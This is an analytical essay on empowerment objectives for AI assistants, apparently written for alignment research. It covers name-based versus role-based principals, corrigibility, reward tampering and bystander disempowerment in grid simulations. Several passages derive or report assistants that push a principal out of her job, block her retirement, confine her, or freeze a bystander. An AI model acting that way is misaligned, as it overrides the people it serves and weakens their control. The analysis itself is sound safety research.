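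Suppose Carla has β = 2 when she is tired and β = 4 when she has rested. A six-item menu is then worth 1.2 bits more to her after a rest. Waiting also lowers the score, because the measure discounts goals that take longer to reach. With γ = 0.9 and ζ = 2, each step of delay subtracts 0.30 bits, so on this comparison alone the assistant would postpone her choice by up to four steps. That delay might be sensible before she buys a house, but it would be annoying when she is choosing lunch.

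When the assistant helps several people, it could raise its score by shifting decisions to those who are already rested, trained or used to its interface. It could also raise its score by teaching Carla, but the formula gives it no reason to prefer that if shifting the decision to Dan takes less effort.

What people know also affects the score. Heitzig and Potham show that their assistant would often commit in advance to how it will respond, because people plan better when they can predict its behavior. They also warn that it might give people false beliefs about each other when accurate beliefs would lead to worse results. Under this measure, better choices are only those that help people reach their goals more often, and false beliefs can sometimes lead to such choices. They suggest a penalty that grows as people's beliefs about others depart from the assistant's model of how those others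 behave.

The assistant also has to estimate β, and an error in either direction lowers the person's power. If it assumes Dan's β is 2, it offers him six items instead of 54, and his power is 2.3 bits instead of 3.8. If it assumes Carla's β is 4, it offers her 54 items, and her power falls from 1.1 bits to −0.3. The model can also represent habits as the probability that a person follows a default behavior instead of choosing. Someone who ignores the menu out of habit 30% of the time loses about 1 bit, however long the menu is.

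A person with unusual goals could look less capable than they are. If what they want is missing from the list, their choices serve none of the listed goals well, and a model limited to those goals may explain the mismatch with a low β. The assistant would then offer them a short menu, making them even less likely to find what they want. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues note more generally that their results hold for the person as modeled and apply to the real person only as far as the model is accurate.

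### Sen's argument about converting resources

Economists and philosophers have argued over a similar problem in utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the highest total well-being, or utility. In *Equality of What?*, Sen (1979) imagines dividing a fixed income between a disabled person and a "pleasure-wizard" who gets twice as much utility from any given income. Total utility is highest when one more unit of income would add the same utility for either person, and to reach that point a utilitarian has to give the disabled person less. The disabled person then has a lower income and would get less utility even from an equal income.

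For example, suppose the pleasure-wizard's utility is the square root of their income, the disabled person's is half the square root of theirs, and there are 100 units of income to divide. An equal split gives utilities of 7.1 and 3.5, for a total of 10.6. Giving the pleasure-wizard 80 units and the disabled person 20 gives utilities of 8.9 and 2.2, for the highest possible total of 11.2.

Sen notes that the utilitarian gives the disabled person less income only if an extra unit of income would do less for them than for the other person when both have the same amount. Having less utility overall isn't enough. An extra unit could instead do more for the disabled person, for instance if a little more money would pay for a wheelchair, and then the utilitarian would give them more.

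An assistant that maximizes a plain sum of power can do the same thing to Carla. Suppose it has twelve items to divide between her menu and Dan's, and each item can go on only one menu. With six items each, Carla has 1.1 bits of power and Dan has 2.3. A seventh item would add 0.17 bits for Dan and nothing for Carla, so she meets both of Sen's conditions. Because Carla is worse at using her menu, the sum is highest when she has three items, half of an equal share, and Dan has nine. That leaves her with 0.9 bits and him with 2.8.

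The analogy has limits, because the effect of a disability depends on how it enters the model as well as how severe it is. Suppose that Carla could reach half as many outcomes as Dan with any given amount of resources, and did so without error. Because bits are logarithmic, she would score exactly 1 bit less than he does, but an extra unit of resources would add just as much to her score as to his. The assistant would then split the resources equally, whereas halving the benefit puts Sen's disabled person at a disadvantage. With the menu, Carla is at a disadvantage because she makes more mistakes as it gets longer.

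Sen's example also involves dividing a fixed amount, but much of an assistant's work does not. Clearing a path for Carla may take nothing from Dan, and then the assistant has a reason to do it even if it maximizes a plain sum of their empowerment.

Sen proposes looking at "basic capabilities," such as being able to move about, get enough food and take part in the life of the community. To show why utility is not enough, Sen describes a disabled person who has trouble moving about but is so cheerful that they have no less utility than anyone else. Measures of power handle this case better than utility because they count what people can do rather than how they feel about it. Heitzig and Potham name Sen's later work on capabilities as an inspiration for their measure.

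Empowerment measures count any goal a person might have, so unless the designer adds weights, being able to walk counts for no more than one item on Dan's menu. Sen acknowledges that capabilities need weights and that the right weights depend on the society. He also points out that one could use an index of capabilities much as a utilitarian uses utility, and judge each person's claim by how much help would raise the index. If the assistant still maximizes a plain sum, measuring power instead of utility does not protect Carla.

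## Defining the principal by name or by role

An assistant that serves only one person doesn't have to divide its help among several people, but its designer still has to specify who that person, the principal, is. If the designer names an individual, that individual remains the principal whatever position they later hold. The designer can instead specify a role, such as the manager of an office or the owner of an account, so that the principal is whoever holds that role at the time.

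A designer could choose between defining the principal by name and by role without noticing. If a household robot recognizes Ann's face and calculates her empowerment, its objective defines the principal by name. If it calculates the empowerment of whoever is registered as its owner, its objective defines the principal by role. The difference matters only once somebody else could become the owner.

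### The value of a swap

Suppose Ann manages an office and is the assistant's principal. With its help, she has 2 bits of power in each period. Ben would have 4 bits in the same job, perhaps because he chooses more reliably from a long list of options. If Ben replaces Ann, he takes over in the second period, and she has 0 bits from then on. The assistant adds up power over all periods with a discount factor of 0.9, so each period counts for 90% as much as the one before.

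Under a role-based definition, the two futures are worth

- Ann stays: 2 / (1 − 0.9) = 20;
- Ben takes over: 2 + 0.9 × 4 / (1 − 0.9) = 38.

The assistant gains 18 bits from the swap. If the definition names Ann, her staying is still worth 20 bits, but a handover is worth only the 2 bits she has in the first period.

More generally, let p_A and p_B be the power that Ann and Ben would each have in the role, *q* the chance that an attempt to swap them succeeds, and *c* what the attempt costs in bits. If a failed attempt has no further consequences, the swap pays under a role-based definition when

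q · γ · (p_B − p_A) / (1 − γ) > c.

With the numbers above, an attempt that reduces Ann's empowerment by 1 bit is worthwhile if it has more than about a 6% chance of success. The incentive shrinks as the assistant becomes more short-sighted. With γ = 0.5 the swap gains only 2 bits, and with γ = 0 it gains nothing.

The formula compares how much power each person would have, not how much power the assistant would add. Suppose that without the assistant, Ann would have 0 bits in the job and Ben would have 3.5. The assistant would then add four times as much power for Ann as for Ben, but it would still score higher by replacing her with him. A designer could instead score the assistant on how much power it adds. It would then keep Ann, but it would also have a reason to prefer whichever manager depended on it most.

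The assistant also needs some influence over who holds the role. An office assistant that drafts performance reviews and reminds people of deadlines has a little, and could use it without doing anything dramatic.

The incentive for an assistant to replace its principal is derived from the formula, and no known experiment has shown an assistant gaining by doing so. The closest evidence comes from simulated recommendation systems. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied systems scored on how accurately they predict what users will click. Such a system can improve its score by predicting better or by ending up with users who are easier to predict. In the simulation, good recommendations made users more likely to return, and users became more interested in whatever they had seen.

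Krueger and colleagues compared ordinary training with a method that trains many recommenders at once and periodically replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best. This favored recommenders whose earlier choices had left them with an easier audience. Recommenders trained this way changed users' interests sooner and by more, and they changed the mix of users more at the same level of performance. The researchers built these effects into the simulation, so the experiment shows that a training method can lead recommenders to act on such an incentive, but it doesn't show how strong the incentive is in practice. The recommenders also had many users instead of a principal, and they maximized accuracy, not empowerment.

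Making the AI short-sighted by setting γ to 0 might not remove the incentive to swap, if another part of the training process rewards long-term results. In a simpler test by Krueger and colleagues, some programs that were supposed to maximize only their immediate reward learned to give some of it up for later rewards.

### Keeping Ann in her job

If the principal is defined as Ann by name, the assistant no longer gains 18 bits by replacing her, but it loses 18 bits if she leaves, even by choice. An assistant that maximized her power would therefore have a reason to resist her retirement.

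Ann's option to retire is part of her power. Suppose her 2 bits come from four things she can bring about at work. Retirement is a fifth, so while she has that option her power is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. The total is 23.2 bits if she always has the option and never uses it, but 2.32 if she retires at once. As in the narrow tunnel, the assistant's score is highest when Ann can leave but stays.

Whether the assistant would leave her free to retire depends on how likely she is to do so. Without the option, her future is worth 20 bits. With it, and with a chance *h* of retiring in each period, her future is worth 2.32 / (0.1 + 0.9h) bits, which falls below 20 once *h* is more than about 1.8%. Above that, the assistant would do better to remove the option, for example by making sure nobody else learns to do her job.

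These figures assume that retirement leaves Ann with no power. If she kept 1.5 bits per period, perhaps because the assistant went with her, retiring immediately would be worth 15.8 bits instead of 2.32, and the assistant would have much less reason to keep her from retiring. But Ben would then run the office without it. If the assistant stayed and still served Ann, it would be using Ben's resources to empower his predecessor.

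Naming Ann as the principal doesn't guarantee that she stays the same person. An assistant might raise her empowerment score by changing her character, for example by giving her simpler goals that she pursues more reliably. The objective would still refer to Ann, and the empowerment formula would not count the change as a loss.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, find a similar pair of faults in assistants that try to satisfy a person's preferences. In one example, Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories and values the first one at −100 points. Seeing it makes him a conspiracy theorist, and he then values each further one at +100 points. An assistant scored by his preferences at each moment will convert him if it looks more than two steps ahead. An assistant scored by his initial preferences will not convert him,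 but it will keep him a conspiracy theorist if he starts out as one.

Scoring by current preferences is like defining the principal by role, and scoring by initial preferences is like defining the principal by name. An important difference is that the converted Bob at least approves of the result, while Ann gets nothing from Ben's success. Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives and found a flaw in every one. Some encouraged unwanted influence, and others were so restrictive that the assistant had to do nothing in many situations.

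### Death, illness and succession

When a named principal dies, every action scores zero, so the objective can no longer guide the assistant. Until then, the assistant has a strong reason to keep her alive, possibly by restricting her freedom. Suppose Ann has a 5% chance of dying in each period, which the assistant could reduce to 1% by keeping her at home. If she goes out, her future is worth 2 / (1 − 0.9 × 0.95), or 13.8 bits. At home, the same 2 bits per period would be worth 18.3. The assistant would therefore confine her if doing so reduced her power by less than about a quarter.

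With a role-based definition, Ann's safety depends on who would succeed her. If Ben would automatically succeed her, her death has the same effect on the score as any other handover, and the assistant gains 18 bits. If her successor would have only 1 bit, the assistant would lose 9 and would have a reason to protect her. A definition that combines name and role, such as "Ann, and after her death her heir," would still give the assistant an incentive to let her die if the heir would have more power than Ann, because the heir is a role.

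A name works best when the principal falls ill. If a stroke reduces Ann's empowerment to half a bit, a named-person assistant goes on serving her and has a reason to help her recover. A role-based assistant would gain if her deputy took over, so it would also gain if she were found unfit. It could supply the evidence, or just schedule her assessment for late in the day, when she is tired. The named-person assistant might instead help hide a real incapacity, because a guardian who took over her decisions would reduce her power.

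### When the principal is a group

A principal can also be a group, such as the board of a charity. "The board" is a role, and replacing one member changes the score just as replacing Ann did. If the members were listed by name instead, the assistant would have a reason to oppose each election, and after enough elections it would be serving a group of former members.

The measure can also favor members who agree with one another. Suppose the board can choose any of four projects by vote, and each project fulfills one goal. If it always reaches a decision, it has 2 bits of goal-attainment power. If disagreements mean that any project it picks has only a 50% chance of going ahead, its power with ζ = 2 falls to 0 bits. Replacing one persistent dissenter could therefore be worth 2 bits per period to an assistant that serves the board as a unit, although the charity may have put that person there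 to slow decisions down. (Adding or removing members raises further problems if the objective sums their individual scores.)

### Serving whoever holds the role now

One possible fix is to score all future periods by the power of the person who holds the role now. The assistant then plans only for Ann while she is the manager, and only for Ben once he takes over. Before then, Ben's power doesn't count, so the assistant no longer gains from his higher score.

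*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) analyzes the same idea, which it calls current-reward-function optimization, for programs that could get more reward by altering their own reward function. In its example, a program pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area on a grid. The user wants diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. The program can visit the user to have the mistake corrected, or step on certain squares to change the rewards itself. An ordinary reward maximizer makes both rocks and diamonds rewarding and collects them all.

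A program that judges the future by its current reward function gains nothing from that trick, but its behavior depends on how it expects to act later. If it takes into account that a correction would change its later actions, it avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. If it plans as though its current function will govern all its actions, it has no reason to avoid the user, so it accepts the correction and collects diamonds.

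In Ann's case, the first kind of planning gives the same result as naming her, with 20 bits if she stays and 2 if she leaves. The second kind can make the assistant indifferent to whether she stays, because it calculates as though it will still be helping Ann after the handover and so values both futures at 20 bits.

That indifference requires the reward function to affect the world only through the program's own behavior. A job rarely meets this condition, because on leaving it Ann would lose her keys, budget and staff as well as the assistant. If leaving would reduce her to 1 bit per period even with the assistant's continued help, a handover is worth 11 bits and the assistant resists it again. The repair therefore works better if the position of principal gives its holder nothing except the assistant's help.

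The training method might determine which kind of planning the assistant does. *Reward Tampering Problems* cites analyses suggesting that Q-learning, a common trial-and-error learning method, may naturally ignore future changes to the reward, while some variants of a related method, SARSA, take them into account. Two assistants with the same written objective but trained differently could then differ in whether they obstruct Ann's retirement.

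An assistant that is indifferent to handovers is indifferent even to hostile ones. If Ben steals Ann's password and registers himself as manager, the assistant's objective gives it no reason to stop him, and it works for him in the next period. An assistant that resists handovers would try to stop Ben, but it would also resist a successor Ann had chosen.

Even a friendly handover from Ann to Ben could go badly. The assistant gives Ben's power no weight until he arrives, so it has no reason to train him or leave him usable records. If Ann is about to leave, the assistant could spend the office's whole budget on giving her more options in her final week.

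### Taking the succession from outside

Another repair is to list the role-holders before the assistant acts, so that it cannot influence the list. The designer estimates who would hold the job in each future period if the assistant left the succession alone. The objective then counts the power of the person listed for each period, even if someone else actually has the job.

Suppose the list names Ann as principal for the first five periods and Ben after that. If the assistant pushes Ann out after one period, the objective still counts her power in periods two to five, which is now zero, and the assistant loses 6.2 bits. If it keeps her on after the fifth period, it loses the power Ben would have had. The assistant therefore gains nothing by changing the handover date, and it has a reason to prepare Ben for the job.

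*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* describes a close equivalent, in which a program maximizes the reward function it would have been given if it had followed some fixed, safe policy. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) go further in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* by letting the designer mark part of the world as "delicate" and scoring each action as though that part had developed naturally, whatever the agent did to it.

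In their example, an agent is trying to reach an ice cream before it melts, but a person is blocking the short path beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path for a reward of 10. If the person's position is delicate, the agent calculates as though the person would still be on the path after a push, so it takes the long way for a reward of 1. If the person falls in for some other reason, it takes the short path. Similarly, if the job of manager were delicate, the assistant would have no reason to remove Ann from the job or keep her in it, but it would adjust once she had left.

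The table compares these objectives, assuming that a handover happens in the second period and that Ben has no power without the job. All the figures follow from the formulas.

| Objective counts | Ann stays | Ben takes over | The assistant has reason to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whoever holds the role | 20 | 38 | bring about the swap |
| Ann, by name | 20 | 2 | resist it |
| Current holder, planning for the change | 20 | 2 | resist it |
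| Current holder, ignoring the change | 20 | 20 | do neither |
| Outside list with only Ann on it | 20 | 2 | resist it |
| Outside list with Ben from period two | 2 | 38 | bring about the swap |
| Outside list with only Ann on it, job marked as delicate | 20 | 20 | do neither |

The sixth row shows what the designer wants if Ann has decided to retire. But the list records what would happen if the assistant did not intervene, so if Ben would seize the job, he goes on the list and the assistant loses 36 bits by stopping him. Marking the job as delicate would only make the assistant indifferent.

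A designer could restrict the list to lawful appointments, but would then have to define "lawful appointment" before the assistant starts work. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020), which studies learning processes that an agent cannot influence, acknowledges this drawback. For example, if an agent is to learn its goal by asking a parent, somebody has to define both "asking" and "parent."

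The list can also be wrong about changes that everyone accepts. Suppose Ann talks to the assistant about her pension and decides to retire two years early. Without the conversation she would have stayed, so she remains on the list, and the assistant keeps working for her even after Ben has taken over her job. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the conversation. Farquhar and colleagues note that, beyond a single step, experiments alone cannot measure the effects their method relies on. A designer needs further assumptions, which are easier to justify in a simulator than in an office.

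Removing an incentive doesn't remove side effects. Farquhar and colleagues tested their method in the recommendation simulation of Krueger and colleagues, with ten types of user and ten types of article. When they marked users' tastes as delicate, tastes drifted more slowly, with little loss of accuracy. Even random recommendations changed tastes somewhat. They deliberately did not mark users' loyalty, which determines who comes back, as delicate, and it kept changing about as fast as before. A designer who protected Ann's preferences but forgot to protect her position would get the same kind of result.

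*Reward Tampering Problems* suggests combining the two repairs. The assistant would plan with the outside list, so it would prepare for Ben's arrival, but it would be indifferent to people changing how the list is made. If the list turned out to be wrong, they could switch the assistant to serving the current holder. This lets people correct honest mistakes, but the assistant also wouldn't resist anyone who gained control of the list.

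### An AI that aims only to be correctable

Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has proposed giving an AI a narrower aim. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) describes an AI whose one overriding objective is to empower designated human principals to guide, correct and control it. An AI that accepts such correction is called corrigible. This objective mainly concerns Ann's control over the AI, rather than everything she could do in the world.

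If Ann ordered the AI to serve Ben instead, that would be one of her corrections, so the AI should obey it. Harms illustrates this with stories about an imaginary AI. If its principal appoints a successor, it obeys that person instead. If the principal dies without naming one, it finishes any order it was carrying out and shuts itself down. When the principal asks it to serve a second person as well, it warns the principal of the risks and then complies. When the second person later orders it to stop serving the first, it refuses because the two have not agreed.

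The proposal is less definite about what makes someone a principal, and it leaves open whether to define the principal by name or by role. Potham and Harms list ways for the AI to store what it knows about its principal, including a written prompt, an external memory and changes to the network itself. They recommend certification for principals and leave control by teams to later research. A formula Harms published in 2024 represents the principal only as a set of values and a set of actions, and the designer decides whose they are.

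The formula defines power as

power = E[v(d)] − E[v(d′)].

Here *v* is a set of values drawn at random from a fixed range of possibilities, v(d) is how good an outcome is by those values, and E is the average over the draws. *d* is the outcome when the person acts on *v*, and *d′* is the outcome when the person acts on a second random draw of values. In both cases the person's actual values are the second draw, so the AI cannot score by reading the person's mind and ignoring their orders.

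Harms gives the example of a queen ordering dinner. She values pizza at 80, cake at 10 and broccoli at −50, and she orders her favorite 90% of the time. If her servants bring what she orders 70% of the time, her power is about 31. If they always bring what she orders, it is about 57. If they always bring her favorite food no matter what she orders, her power is zero, even though she gets her favorite more often than in the other two cases.

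To discourage manipulation, Harms multiplied the AI's effect on power by a second number, which falls as the principal's likely values move away from what they would have been if the AI had done nothing. If the formula refers to a role, this gives some protection against a swap, because replacing Ann with someone who has very different values lowers the second number. But replacing her with someone who has the same values and gives orders more reliably raises the score without any penalty.

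Harms recognized from the start that the second number was too crude. It would discourage the AI from teaching its principal philosophy, and it could prevent the AI from defending the principal against manipulation by others. Also, if the score weighted every moment equally, the AI could stay bound by an early command no matter how often the principal later withdrew it. Harms suggested focusing on the principal's present values, which is similar to the fix of having the AI serve whoever holds the role now.

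In 2025 Harms reported a much worse fault. The formula subtracts E[v(d′)], a term for cases in which people act on their real values. An AI can make that term very low, and so raise its score, by making the world terrible whenever people's actions match their values, as they usually do in real life. Harms kept the formula only as a cautionary tale, but still considers corrigibility a more promising target than trying to give an AI the full range of human values.

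There is a good case for that view. An assistant that maximizes Ann's power obstructs her retirement because retiring would reduce that power. An AI whose only aim is to be corrigible has nothing else to protect, and Ann could even correct it about whom it serves. A partial success might also be recoverable, since a mostly corrigible AI would help people find its remaining faults. Harms has since become less confident about this recoverability. A small change to a system can have a large effect on how corrigible it is, and the faults that testers can see may disappear well before the AI is reliably corrigible.

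The proposal's main weakness is that much of the difficulty now lies in defining "principal" and "correct." Some people are easier to give control to than others. Suppose Ben understands the AI's code and answers its questions at once, while Ann is busy and finds its reports confusing. If the objective refers to a role, the AI has a reason to prefer Ben in that role. If it names Ann, the AI has a reason to compete for her attention. In one of Harms's stories, an AI follows its principal around the house so that he will notice its flaws. The proposal also needs a definition of manipulation, and Harms accepts that there isn't a good one yet. In addition to obedience, Potham and Harms call for technical limits that would hold regardless of the principal's commands.

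The orderly successions in the stories describe how Harms wants an AI to behave, but the formula meant to produce that behavior has failed. There is also little evidence from training. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* is a research plan, and Harms said in an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded in October 2025 that essentially no empirical work had followed the original proposal.

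## Measuring what people outside the objective lose

An assistant can serve the right principal faithfully and still take power away from bystanders, whose losses do not lower its score.

Most of the evidence about bystanders comes from one University of Washington project, whose paper has two versions. *When Empowerment Disempowers* (Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner, November 2025) reports tests in hand-designed simulated grids. The later revision, *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, adds a theorem and tests in randomly generated grids. The two versions count losses differently, so their figures are not directly comparable.

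### Power lost over an episode

The revised paper adds up a bystander's disempowerment over a whole episode, meaning one run of the simulation from start to finish. For Ben, it is

D_B = Σₜ E_B(sₜ) under the reference policy − Σₜ E_B(sₜ) under the trained assistant.

E_B(sₜ) is Ben's empowerment in the situation at step *t*. Chance affects what happens in a run, so each sum is an average over many runs. If D_B is positive, Ben has lost empowerment.

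Suppose an episode lasts ten steps and Ben has 2 bits at every step under the reference policy, for a total of 20. With the trained assistant, he has 2 bits for the first three steps. Then a box closes one end of his hallway, and he has 1 bit for the remaining seven. His total is 13, so D_B is 7 bits.

A sum over time can give the same total for a short, severe loss as for a long, mild one, even though Ben might feel very differently about the two. If the assistant holds him completely still for four steps, he loses his full 2 bits at each step, for a total of 8. He also loses 8 bits if the assistant takes away 1 of his 2 bits at each of eight steps.

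The result also depends on how many steps ahead the calculation covers, which is three in the revised experiments. If Ben is in a long hallway and can stay put or move one square at a time, he can end up on any of seven squares within three steps, which gives him at most 2.81 bits. A box right beside him would leave four squares, or 2 bits, but a box four squares away wouldn't lower his total until he walked toward it. This limit matters less in the experiments than it would in a house, because their grids are only five squares by five. From the middle of an empty grid, Ben could reach every square except the corners in three steps.

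Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, raises a more basic problem with subtracting bits. Oberman wants the difference between two levels of power to show how much less a person can attain than they could at the start, and judges that empowerment doesn't meet this requirement. For example, suppose Ben can reach four rooms but only cares about his workshop. If the assistant blocks the workshop, Ben loses everything he wanted, but his empowerment falls by only 0.42 bits. It would fall by 2 bits if the assistant instead blocked the three rooms he doesn't care about.

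Oberman proposes instead calculating how much value a person can still guarantee for themselves, judged by the goals they had at the start. That would handle the workshop correctly, but it would require knowing Ben's goals, which empowerment was meant to avoid.

The objection casts more doubt on how large a loss is than on whether there is one. Oberman points out that measures of power agree whenever one situation offers every future that another does, plus others. If a box only takes options away from Ben, he is worse off by any such measure. Yang and colleagues also found that bystanders lost both reward and empowerment, so at least some of the losses affected what the simulated bystanders were trying to do.

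### When losses outweigh accidental gains

An assistant that ignores Ben will sometimes help him by accident, for instance by clearing a path that he also uses. The theorem in the revised paper gives a condition under which such gains cannot make up for his losses. It uses three quantities:

- η is how often the assistant takes actions that help the user and cost the bystander;
- δ is the least that each of these actions costs the bystander, in bits;
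- ε is the most that the bystander gains per step, on average, from everything else the assistant does.

The bystander loses power overall if

ηδ > ε.

Suppose the assistant takes such an action in 20% of its steps and Ben loses at least 0.5 bits each time, for an average loss of at least 0.1 bits per step. If his accidental gains are at most 0.06 bits per step, his net loss is at least 0.04 bits per step, or 2 bits over a 50-step episode. If the assistant took these actions half as often, ηδ would be 0.05, which is less than 0.06, so the theorem would no longer guarantee a net loss, although Ben could still have one.

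The theorem is close to bookkeeping, and it doesn't predict how often the condition will hold in practice. But it shows that small losses are enough if they happen often. It applies even if Ann and Ben want the same things, because their goals don't appear in it.

It does not mention their abilities either, but ability can affect δ. Suppose the assistant closes a door that leads to eight places, leaving the bystander with only one. Someone who could have reached all eight loses 3 bits, while someone who could have reached only two loses 1 bit. If the assistant does this kind of thing in 5% of its steps, the more capable bystander loses an average of 0.15 bits per step and the less capable one loses 0.05. If accidental gains are at most 0.06 bits per step, the theorem guarantees a net loss for the more capable bystander but not for the less capable one. An assistant that counts only Ann's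 power has no reason to avoid harming either bystander, and the more capable one has more to lose. This follows from the formula, but the experiments do not test it.

### Four ways to lose power

The first version uses example grids to show how the losses come about. Each grid contains a user, a bystander, an assistant and some boxes. The user and the bystander are computer programs. Each learned by trial and error to reach its own goal and receives a reward for reaching it, whatever the other does. The assistant isn't given either goal.

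In the first grid, the assistant can push and pull boxes next to it. The user starts trapped in a corner. The assistant pushes a box to the right, which gives the user more room but shuts the bystander in a hallway. Stepping aside without touching the box would have helped the user just as much. The assistant could pull the box back afterward, but it never does.

When the assistant can push but not pull, it can't undo some of its mistakes. In the example grid for this condition, the assistant helped the user less than when it could also pull, but disempowered the bystander to a similar degree. Weakening an assistant can therefore make it less helpful to the user without reducing the harm to bystanders.

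The assistant in the third grid has no body, so it can't physically block anyone. It can move any box in the grid by one square, which gives it many more moves to choose from, but it still moved boxes in ways that disempowered the bystander.

The fourth assistant can do the same and can also freeze the bystander for four steps. It learned to do this more often as training went on, and the user's empowerment rose while the bystander's fell. Its reward included only the user's empowerment, with no term for freezing the bystander.

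The researchers tried four objectives in each grid. Each rewarded the user's empowerment or choice without reference to a goal. The bystander lost power under all four in every grid, and the differences were statistically significant.

The researchers designed these grids themselves, however, and they say the effect depends on a bottleneck, such as a hallway that only one person can pass through at a time. They put the user in a corner to make the contrast as strong as possible, but they think a bystander could lose power without that arrangement.

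They then made 110 variations of the first grid by moving the goal and a key. The bystander lost power in 106 of them. In the other four, the goal was in the hallway, so the assistant couldn't push the box there.

The 96% rate comes from 110 variations that move the goals but keep the same walls, boxes and starting positions. An assistant that maximizes empowerment ignores goals, so moving them is unlikely to change its behavior much. The result is good evidence that conflicting goals do not cause the harm, but much weaker evidence of how common the harm would be in other environments.

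### Random grids

The revised paper addresses that weakness with a program that generates layouts at random. The researchers tested 100 layouts for each of the assistant's four levels of capability and compared empowerment with goal inference. The table shows the share of layouts in which the bystander lost power.

| What the assistant can do | Empowerment | Goal inference |
|---|---|---|
| Move boxes next to it (two versions) | 43% and 56% | 49% and 61% |
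| Move any box, without a body | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

When the assistant maximizes empowerment, the rates are far below the 96% from the first version's variations, so the hand-designed grid was not typical. They are still high for an assistant that was not asked to hurt anyone. The table shows how often bystanders lost power, but not how much they lost.

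Goal inference did worse at every level. With 100 layouts in each condition, the gaps of five and six points for assistants that move nearby boxes could easily be chance, but the gaps of 27 and 69 points could not. Empowerment is therefore not the only objective that leads to bystander losses. An assistant built to help Ann reach her goal has no more incentive to protect Ben than one built only to increase her options.

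The two objectives diverged sharply when the assistant could freeze the bystander, probably because they reward different things. A frozen bystander can't step into the user's path. This helps an assistant that is trying to get the user to a particular place, because the bystander could get in the way anywhere along the route. An assistant that maximizes the user's options over the next three steps benefits only if the bystander is close enough to take one of those options away. Otherwise, freezing wastes a turn that the assistant could spend moving a box. It may even backfire, since a person frozen in a narrow passage is an obstacle.

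This fits the first version, in which an empowerment assistant learned to freeze the bystander, but the researchers had built that grid around a bottleneck. In most random layouts, the assistant would have had less to gain from freezing the bystander.

Giving the assistant more abilities did not have a consistent effect on how often it harmed bystanders. Under empowerment, the assistant that could move any box harmed them less often than assistants that had to walk up to a box, possibly because it had more ways to help the user and could not block anyone with its own body. Adding the freeze made little difference under empowerment but raised the rate of harm under goal inference from 58% to 96%. A designer therefore needs to know both an assistant's abilities and its objective to judge how dangerous it will be to bystanders.

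The generator always starts the user trapped, so the random layouts don't represent ordinary situations, and the assistant has a strong reason to move boxes from the beginning. If the user could already go where they liked, the assistant would have less reason to move boxes, and bystanders might lose less often.

### Comparing with a random assistant

The reference policy in these tests is an assistant that acts at random. Such an assistant still moves boxes, and sometimes freezes people if it can, so it is not a neutral baseline.

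Suppose Ben has 2 bits when he is free to move, and the reference policy, a random assistant, keeps him frozen a quarter of the time, so he averages 1.5 bits per step. A trained assistant that never freezes him but blocks part of his hallway might leave him with 1.6. By this measure, he gains 0.1 bits per step, although he would have had 2 bits if the assistant had done nothing. This could partly explain why the empowerment assistant's rate was lowest in the condition with freezing.

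The measure can also overstate the harm an assistant does. Suppose Ben starts behind a box, which leaves him with 1 bit instead of 2, and a random assistant knocks the box aside at the start of half the runs. His average under this reference policy is 1.5 bits per step. A trained assistant that goes straight to Ann leaves him with 1 bit, so the measure shows a loss of 0.5 bits per step even though the assistant never touched anything near him. The rates in the table may therefore include both harm the trained assistant did and accidental help it didn't give.

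*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) compares several baselines for penalizing an AI that disrupts its surroundings. Comparing the present with the starting state penalizes the AI for changes that other people make. In the paper's example, a dish of sushi moves along a conveyor belt toward a hungry customer. If the customer ate it, the starting state would be out of reach, so the AI takes the dish off the belt to avoid a penalty. Similarly, measuring Ben's loss from the starting state would count him as disempowered whenever he locked himself in his own room.

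Another option is to compare the present with what would have happened if the AI had done nothing. This would remove both of the errors above in measuring Ben's loss, since an inactive assistant neither freezes him nor moves his box. Krakovna and colleagues refine this by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment, while also tracking its later effects. Unlike a total for the episode, this would show which push of which box took away Ben's options.

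An inactive assistant is not always the right baseline either. If the assistant normally opens Ben's door every morning, an inactive one leaves him locked in, and by comparison one that opens the door only halfway appears to help him. But for boxes in a grid, this baseline would show more clearly what the assistant took away. Reporting results against both baselines would have shown how many of the losses in the table depend on which one is used.

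### People who never adapt

In the first version, the researchers trained the simulated user and bystander alongside a random assistant so that both people would encounter many different situations. They then fixed both people's behavior and trained the assistant. If the assistant later closed the hallway, the bystander could not learn to object, leave earlier or take another route.

Real people would do some of these things, so the measured losses could be too high. They could also be too low, because a person who keeps finding the hallway blocked might stop trying to use it, and an assistant that learns from their behavior could conclude that they don't need it.

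The grids also reduce power to movement, and AI systems in use today mostly affect bystanders in other ways. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 58 studies of language-model assistants built around one user. It identifies 118 cases in which another person's involvement created a risk. In some, the assistant mistook a nearby person's speech for the user's request. In others, it brought private information from the user's messages into an interaction with someone else. Most of the people involved were using or talking to the assistant, but about a fifth had no direct contact with it and were involved only because, for example, a microphone picked up their voices or the user's email contained their names.

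The review supports the general worry that an assistant built for one person will affect others. It can't show how often that happens, because Chen and colleagues included only studies that reported a risk, and it doesn't measure anyone's empowerment. Some of the situations contain a bottleneck like the hallway. A home with one thermostat can have only one temperature at a time, so an assistant that gives one resident full control of the setting takes control from the others. Leaked information is harder to fit into the measure, because it may limit what a person can do months later, well beyond the range of a calculation that covers three steps.

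The researchers varied what the assistant could do but not what the people could do. No one in the grids was designed to be faster, more reliable or better equipped than anyone else. The assistant favored the user because the user was the person named in the objective. If the researchers had swapped the two labels, they would have expected it to favor the other person. The results are therefore evidence that an assistant will favor its designated user at a bystander's expense, but not that it will favor a more capable person over a less capable one.

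### Counting the bystander's power too

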